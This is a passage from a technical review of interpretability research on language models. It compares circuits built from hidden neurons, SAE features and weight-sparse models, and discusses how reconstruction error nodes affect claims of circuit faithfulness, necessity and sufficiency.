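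The better method, RelP, needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. For each input, it treats the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and part of the MLP's nonlinear function as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input. If these are 2x and 3x, and x is 1, their product is 6 but its gradient is 12. Multiplying the gradient by x would give the input twice its real contribution, and halving it gives the correct 6. RelP uses these simplifications only to rank the nodes, so the circuit scores still come from the original model.

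The results held, with some variation, when the researchers ranked neurons without paired sentences. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, circuits built from hidden neurons were again much smaller than those built from MLP outputs, and nearly as small as those built from SAE features. Enlarging the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries from about 16,000 to 65,000 features had little effect on the size of the SAE circuits.

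These findings weaken the earlier comparison, in which neuron circuits needed many times more nodes than feature circuits. Much of that gap came from using output coordinates as neurons, and some came from the ranking method. The new comparison favoured the SAEs in one respect, because their circuits could include error terms, each counted as one node despite having 4,096 coordinates. The neuron circuits matched the SAE circuits for MLP outputs without error terms.

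A circuit of hidden neurons still leaves part of the model unexplained. The test ablates only MLP neurons, so the attention heads still run on whatever remains. The 200 neurons are therefore enough for agreement only in combination with attention, whose contribution the circuit doesn't describe. The circuit is also large once connections are counted. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8.

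### Can people read the neurons?

Small circuits are useful explanations only if people can tell what the nodes represent. Arora and colleagues used descriptions a language model had written for each neuron. In a 500-neuron circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", many neurons had relevant descriptions. Neurons at the subject and the following preposition tended to encode the grammatical number of a noun, while neurons at the last word tended to encode that of the verb.

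They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

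But the neurons in a group may not match its label exactly. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The diagram also leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers had already excluded 12 others by hand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They did not ask people to compare these neurons with SAE features, so the study shows that hidden neurons can make circuits as small as those made from SAE features, but not that the neurons are as easy to understand.

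### Training a model to have simple circuits

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) also used the model's own neurons, but trained new models to make the neurons easier to understand. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept across many neurons.

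They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target when all other nodes were held at their mean values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same training loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged task performance.

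The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its path from the opening quotation mark to the closing one contains no error nodes. The first MLP produces one signal that detects any opening mark and another that distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the last token, where it determines the closing mark.

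The circuit for counting brackets averages a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens. This led to a new prediction that a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to fail to detect that it is inside a nested list. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

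Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a given total size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but worsens the model's predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable ordinary ones.

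### Are the pruned circuits real?

A circuit without error nodes can still misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories. In two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary one. Drori then tested a nonsense task in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

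The search could ablate many different combinations of nodes, so it could produce a mechanism that the full model doesn't have. In one circuit for choosing a pronoun, the attention head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, although in the full model it focused on the name.

In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits on prompts where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model wasn't using this shortcut, because it also gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, but many of the circuits failed almost completely on those prompts.

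Drori blames the search method, not weight-sparse training. He also thinks that mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, may give more faithful circuits than the zero ablation he used. One reader suspected, but had not checked, that recent work on neuron circuits had a similar problem. The danger is probably smaller when researchers select nodes by attribution, as Arora and colleagues did, because this method doesn't directly search for the best-scoring set of ablations.

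### Connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one

A circuit in a weight-sparse model doesn't by itself explain any other model. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one and linked the two with bridges. Before each attention block and each MLP, an encoder translates the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. Training penalises inaccurate translations and changes in the output when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

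In a first test, the researchers found a coordinate in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They switched this coordinate from double to single and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which then gave a single quotation mark a much higher probability. In a similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker.

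But the bridges reintroduce reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge is a kind of SAE whose features are the sparse model's residual activations. Any part of the ordinary model's activation that the decoder can't reproduce is again an error term, which a circuit in the sparse model doesn't account for. The successful tests show that the two models share some usable information, but not that they process it in the same way.

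### What each method gives up

| Method | What remains unexplained | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More active features | A smaller error term | Features are harder to describe |
| Training on the output | Errors that matter less to the output | Features may use routes that the model doesn't |
| Skip transcoder | A smaller error term and a linear path | The linear path has no named parts |
| Hidden neurons | Attention, and neurons with no clear meaning | Hundreds of nodes and many more edges |
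| Weight-sparse model | Nodes outside the circuit | 100 to 1,000 times the computation, for a different model |
| Weight-sparse model with bridges | The same nodes, and translation errors | Training a second model for each one studied |

For a model that already exists, hidden neurons are the easiest alternative to use because they require no extra training. Arora and colleagues argue that every new dictionary method should be compared with them. If a dictionary's circuits are no smaller than the neuron circuits, its error term, which the neurons don't have, is justified only if its features are sufficiently easier to understand.

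## Can a feature circuit be called faithful when errors carry part of the effect?

Using dictionary features instead of hidden neurons introduces reconstruction error, so researchers have to accept error nodes, and they usually include these nodes when they compute faithfulness scores. Whether such a circuit is faithful depends on the definition of faithfulness. Under the formula, a circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's performance after the experimenter ablates everything else. Lamsiyah and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" for a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to identify computations that the original model uses. An error node can help a circuit reproduce the model's performance without identifying any computation.

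### The case for yes

Because the circuit includes the error terms, the decomposition is exact, and the graph describes the original model rather than an approximation of it. Marks and colleagues call this a "principled decomposition" of behaviour into contributions from features and from components the SAEs have not yet captured.

The published diagrams also mark the errors, drawing them as triangles and features as rectangles, so readers can see which parts of the circuit are unexplained. Older circuits, built from attention heads and MLP blocks, don't mark this. The output of an MLP block in one of those circuits is a whole vector that nobody has decomposed, much like an error node, and researchers still call the circuit faithful if it reproduces the behaviour. A feature circuit with error nodes improves on these older circuits because people can interpret at least part of what each block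 contributes.

The effects of the named features can be measured whatever the errors contain. An edit that keeps the error term moves the activation only along the directions of the named features, so any change in the model's answer comes from those features. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast this with edits that insert only the altered reconstruction, which also remove the error. If the feature edit lowers the metric m by 1.0 and removing the error lowers it by another 1.5, the experimenter measures a drop of 2.5 and may credit all of it to the feature.

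### A dictionary with no features

The case against calling such a circuit faithful starts with a dictionary whose features are never active. A circuit made only of this dictionary's error nodes passes every activation on unchanged, so its faithfulness score is exactly 1. The score would be the same for any model, behaviour and set of prompts, so it gives no information about how the model works.

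Nobody would publish that circuit, but the same thing happens gradually as features are deleted from the dictionary. If a model has a single site with 100 active features, a circuit might keep 40 of them and the error node. Deleting those 40 from the dictionary moves their contributions into the error term, which the circuit keeps, so the circuit passes on exactly the same activation as before. Deleting the other 60, which the circuit had held at their means, moves their contributions into the error term too, so they vary freely again.

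| Dictionary | Features in the circuit | Error nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 features | 40 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Without the 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Without any | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Deleting all the features that people could interpret made the circuit smaller and raised its faithfulness score. A faithfulness score that includes errors therefore can't by itself measure how much the circuit explains. This argument assumes an SAE that keeps every feature above a threshold, because a TopK SAE would select other features to replace the deleted ones.

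Scoring the circuit a second time with the error terms ablated shows whether its faithfulness depends on them. Reporting this score concedes the objection that errors don't count as explanation, because it judges how much the circuit explains by how well it works without them. The second score may also be lower for reasons that have little to do with missing features, since ablating an error term removes its corrections to the dictionary's mistakes. It is safer to decide first what to claim about the circuit and then choose the treatment of errors that tests that claim.

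### Four claims about a circuit

| Claim | Test | When the errors defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: these features affect the behaviour | Change the features and keep the errors | If the errors normally cancel the effect |
| Necessity: removing the features removes the behaviour | Ablate the features and keep every error | If the behaviour survives |
| Sufficiency: the features alone can produce the behaviour | Keep the features and ablate the errors and all other features | If performance falls well short of the full model's |
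| Whole mechanism: the circuit shows everything the model does here | All of the above, plus tests of the edges and of other routes | If any sizeable part of the effect passes through them |

Influence is the easiest claim to support, and unexplained error usually does not undermine it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an exception from a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, in which a patch changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using. The patched direction combined a component that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a normally inactive component that could affect the output.

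A small invented example shows what the error term does in such a case. The activation is (0, 0) for a singular noun and (2, 0) for a plural one. Later layers don't use the first coordinate, and m is three times the second coordinate, which is zero on all ordinary text. The dictionary's only feature points along (1, 1), so it reconstructs (2, 0) as (1, 1) and leaves an error of (1, −1).

| Patched from the plural sentence | Activation | m |
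|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The feature | (1, 1) | 3 |
| The error | (1, −1) | −3 |
| Both | (2, 0) | 0 |

Patching the feature alone has a real effect, but in the unmodified model the error always cancels it. An SAE is unlikely to learn such a feature, because the direction (1, 0) would reconstruct these activations perfectly. A slightly tilted feature would still have a milder form of the same problem. When a feature and the error at the same site have large effects of opposite sign, there is reason to suspect this kind of cancellation.

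In a test of necessity, keeping the errors makes the test harder to pass, because the behaviour can survive through them. Freezing them at their clean values usually makes it harder still, since they contain information from before the ablation. In a test of sufficiency, the same frozen errors would make the test easier to pass. So a convention for treating errors that makes one test stricter can make the other easier.

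A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, as when a model has two complete mechanisms for the same task. Even a circuit that passes the tests for both sufficiency and necessity with no reconstruction error may not show the model's own mechanism. The transcoder that recognised one repeated input was an example.

### Removing gender from a classifier

SHIFT, the method Marks and colleagues used to make the biography classifiers ignore gender, is a good test of influence and necessity. Each classifier is linear, and its input is one layer's residual stream, averaged over all the words of a biography. The features Marks and colleagues removed included one that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept others, including one active on words such as "RN" and "nurse".

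The table gives accuracies in per cent on balanced data, in which half of each profession are women. "Worst" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, such as male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia-70M | Profession: Gemma-2-2B | Gender: Pythia-70M | Gender: Gemma-2-2B | Worst: Pythia-70M | Worst: Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
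| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

In Pythia-70M, ablating 55 of the circuit's 67 features raised the classifier's profession accuracy by nearly 27 points. It also removed about nine tenths of the classifier's gender accuracy above 50 per cent, the score it would get if it ignored gender. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating 43 of 46 features removed about 95 per cent of the gender accuracy above that baseline. Ablating the same number of random features made almost no difference in either model. The classifier's use of gender therefore depended on the chosen features, and this conclusion does not require interpreting any error node.

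The names people gave the features were also useful. For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to pick the features that contributed most to gender accuracy. In Pythia-70M, removing these features gave 88.5 per cent accuracy for profession and 54.3 per cent for gender, almost the same as when people chose the features without the labels. In Gemma-2-2B, using the labels did somewhat better than human judgement on profession, at 80.8 per cent. Choosing neurons in the same way worked much less well. Gender accuracy fell only to 73.2 per cent in Pythia-70M and rose to 84.3 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, because the neurons that mattered most for gender were also useful for profession.

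The result for Gemma-2-2B is weaker than the fall in gender accuracy suggests. Profession accuracy rose only from 67.7 to 76.0 per cent, and accuracy for the worst group was no higher than 50.0 per cent, so the ablation had also damaged the information about profession. Retraining compensated for this damage and raised profession accuracy to the level of a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues had also chosen the Gemma-2-2B layer where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement.

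None of this shows that the remaining features suffice to recognise a profession. After SHIFT, 12 features of the Pythia-70M circuit and three of the Gemma-2-2B circuit remained. But the retrained classifiers took a whole vector as input, which still included every feature outside the circuit and everything the dictionaries had failed to reconstruct. The 95.0 per cent accuracy may therefore come largely from features that nobody examined, or from error terms. A test of sufficiency would keep only the 12 or three remaining features, ablate all other features and every error term, and measure profession accuracy again, but Marks and colleagues report no such test.

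Practical success is also poor evidence about a model's mechanism. A method that uses no circuit and classifies biographies by their similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", reached 90.2 per cent accuracy for profession in Gemma-2-2B, better than SHIFT before retraining.

Necessity can depend on the dictionary too. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that are active on a single word and its variants, so their correct label is hardly in doubt. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting these features significantly lowered the model's logit for the word in 178 of 208 layers. But the size of the effect varied between families of SAEs, even on the same base model. With features from the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time,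 whereas features from two other families were much harder to replace. Cho and colleagues suspect that the training recipe explains the difference. A feature can thus fail a necessity test because something else in the model compensates for its removal, and a feature that passes with one dictionary may not pass with another.

### Does one circuit describe the task?

Calling a graph the mechanism for a task also implies that the model uses it on most of that task's prompts and needs it less for other tasks. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity. They measured both for feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B on six tasks, including two-digit addition, copying a colour from a passage and school science questions.

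For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the features by attribution score and kept the top tenth as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consists of the features that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit and then each other task's circuit, and compared the drops in accuracy on the same task. The specificity gap is the difference between these drops, as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

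| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Hidden MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Circuits of heads and blocks are the same on nearly every prompt, but they are also nearly the same for every task. Feature circuits are more specific to a task. Ablating a task's own circuit removed all accuracy on addition. On the colour task and the science questions, it removed 55 to 72 per cent of accuracy, compared with 26 to 31 per cent when another task's circuit was ablated. But feature circuits vary from prompt to prompt. On average, the features shared across a task's prompts make up only about a sixth of the features attribution selects on a given prompt. The share was 41 per cent for addition, but only 2 to 5 per cent for the science questions and the logic task. When Li and Subramani required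 a feature to appear on three quarters of the prompts, the share was at most 8.4 per cent for any task.

Each prompt's circuit contained at least a thousand features, many of which presumably had tiny effects. Noise from these features probably does not fully explain the low reuse, because the pattern held for cut-offs from the top 1 per cent to the top 30 per cent. Larger dictionaries did not increase reuse either. Feature circuits did have one clear advantage over neuron circuits in that they were smaller, averaging 226 units against 2,242.

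Low reuse limits the claim about a feature circuit to what the prompts have in common, but it doesn't make the circuit false. The prompts may share only the template, as in the task of naming the recipient. Marks and colleagues found something similar when they automatically built circuits for thousands of groups of similar predictions. In one group, the model predicted the word "to" before a verb. The circuit for that group contained two separate mechanisms, one for words that an infinitive can follow directly, as in "asked to", and one for objects, as in "asked us to".

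Li and Subramani scored only features and held the errors fixed, so their figures don't show how consistent the error nodes are. Counting errors as nodes would probably raise reuse, because each error node stands for a whole site, such as an MLP block, and so recurs even though the vector inside it differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a prompt's circuit has 100 nodes, of which 20 are error nodes that appear every time and 80 are features with a reuse of 17.3 per cent. Overall reuse is then 34 per cent.

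### Do the effects of single features add up?

A circuit diagram gives each feature its own effect. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how well the sum of such effects predicts the effect of several features together. At one layer and token of each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and ran the model with 384 random subsets of them, removing the rest of the 16. Everything else in the activation stayed fixed, including the error term. They fitted an additive model, with one number per feature, to the results from 256 of the subsets and used it to predict the results from the other 128.

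Their measure is the share of the variation in the output that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{variance left by the best additive model}}{\text{total variance over the subsets}}$$

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each of three models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, for a total of 18 settings. The additive model usually did well. Its ranking of the unseen subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 settings. The effects of SAE features were also closer to additive than those of other directions. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was 2.2 per cent with the SAE's features and 12.0 per cent when the same part of the activation was divided along random directions.

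These results are more favourable than circuit scores would be, because the additive model gives each feature its average effect over many combinations, while circuit scores measure each feature's effect against one background. Two invented features illustrate the difference.

| Features kept | m | Best additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| A | 2 | 2.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 |
| A and B | 4 | 3.75 |

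The additive model is never off by more than 0.25 and leaves only 3 per cent of the variance unexplained. Removing A from the pair lowers m by 3, and removing B lowers it by 2. These effects add up to 5, but removing both features lowers m by only 4. To find out what a group of features does, an experimenter should therefore ablate the whole group, as SHIFT does, instead of adding up the scores of its members.

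Adding up the effects of individual features works much less well for steering, where an experimenter pushes features beyond their ordinary values. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering features in Llama-3.1 8B in 1,024 ways and measured the response on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model's ranking had a correlation of only 0.587 with the true ranking. Including terms for pairs of features raised this to 0.779, which still left 39 per cent of the variance unexplained.

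A smaller reconstruction error does not guarantee that effects will add up. Across six SAEs for the same site in Gemma-3 1B, the unexplained variance of the activation was almost uncorrelated with mistakes in predicting joint effects (correlations between −0.11 and 0.03). The additivity measure correlated with those mistakes at 0.20 to 0.43.

These experiments held the error term fixed, so they could not measure interactions between features and errors. Those interactions determine whether effects measured with the errors in place still hold without them. The same design could measure these interactions if the experimenter treated the error term as a seventeenth item and sometimes removed it.

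### What a paper would have to report

Two invented circuits with the same headline score show which further measurements a reader needs.

| Measurement | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, errors selected like features | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness, all errors ablated | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Score after ablating only the circuit's features | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Errors' share of the effect, at the site where it is largest | 8–12% | 50–65% |
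| Faithfulness on the middle half of prompts | 0.72–0.88 | 0.30–1.20 |

Circuit A's features are necessary for the behaviour and nearly sufficient without the error terms. Circuit B's features may well influence the behaviour, but most of it remains without them, and they reproduce little of it alone. The headline score of 0.80 is not evidence that B's features are either sufficient or necessary, and it doesn't distinguish B from A.

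To make faithfulness scores comparable, a paper should state whether it recomputed the errors or froze them, what value replaced an ablated error, and whether the empty circuit and the full model received the same treatment. It should report the errors' share of the effect as a range, with one end measured by patching the errors before the features and the other by patching them after, because the interaction between errors and features can't be assigned to either alone. It should report this share separately for each site, since shares from different layers overlap.

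A plot of m(C) against m(M), with one point per prompt, would show the spread over prompts better than a list of ratios, because it would show both the prompts where the model's output is uncertain and any split between successes and failures. A second plot with the errors ablated would show the prompts on which the circuit's performance depends on them.

Published papers provide only part of the evidence needed to answer this question. Marks and colleagues plot faithfulness with and without errors, but they average it over prompts and show the errors' effects only as shading. Li and Subramani compare circuits across prompts and tasks, but always with the errors frozen. Their results can support claims that the features influence the model's output and, on several tasks, that they are necessary for it. Claiming that the features are sufficient would require runs with the errors ablated, and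 claiming to explain the whole mechanism would also require explaining any effect lost in those runs.
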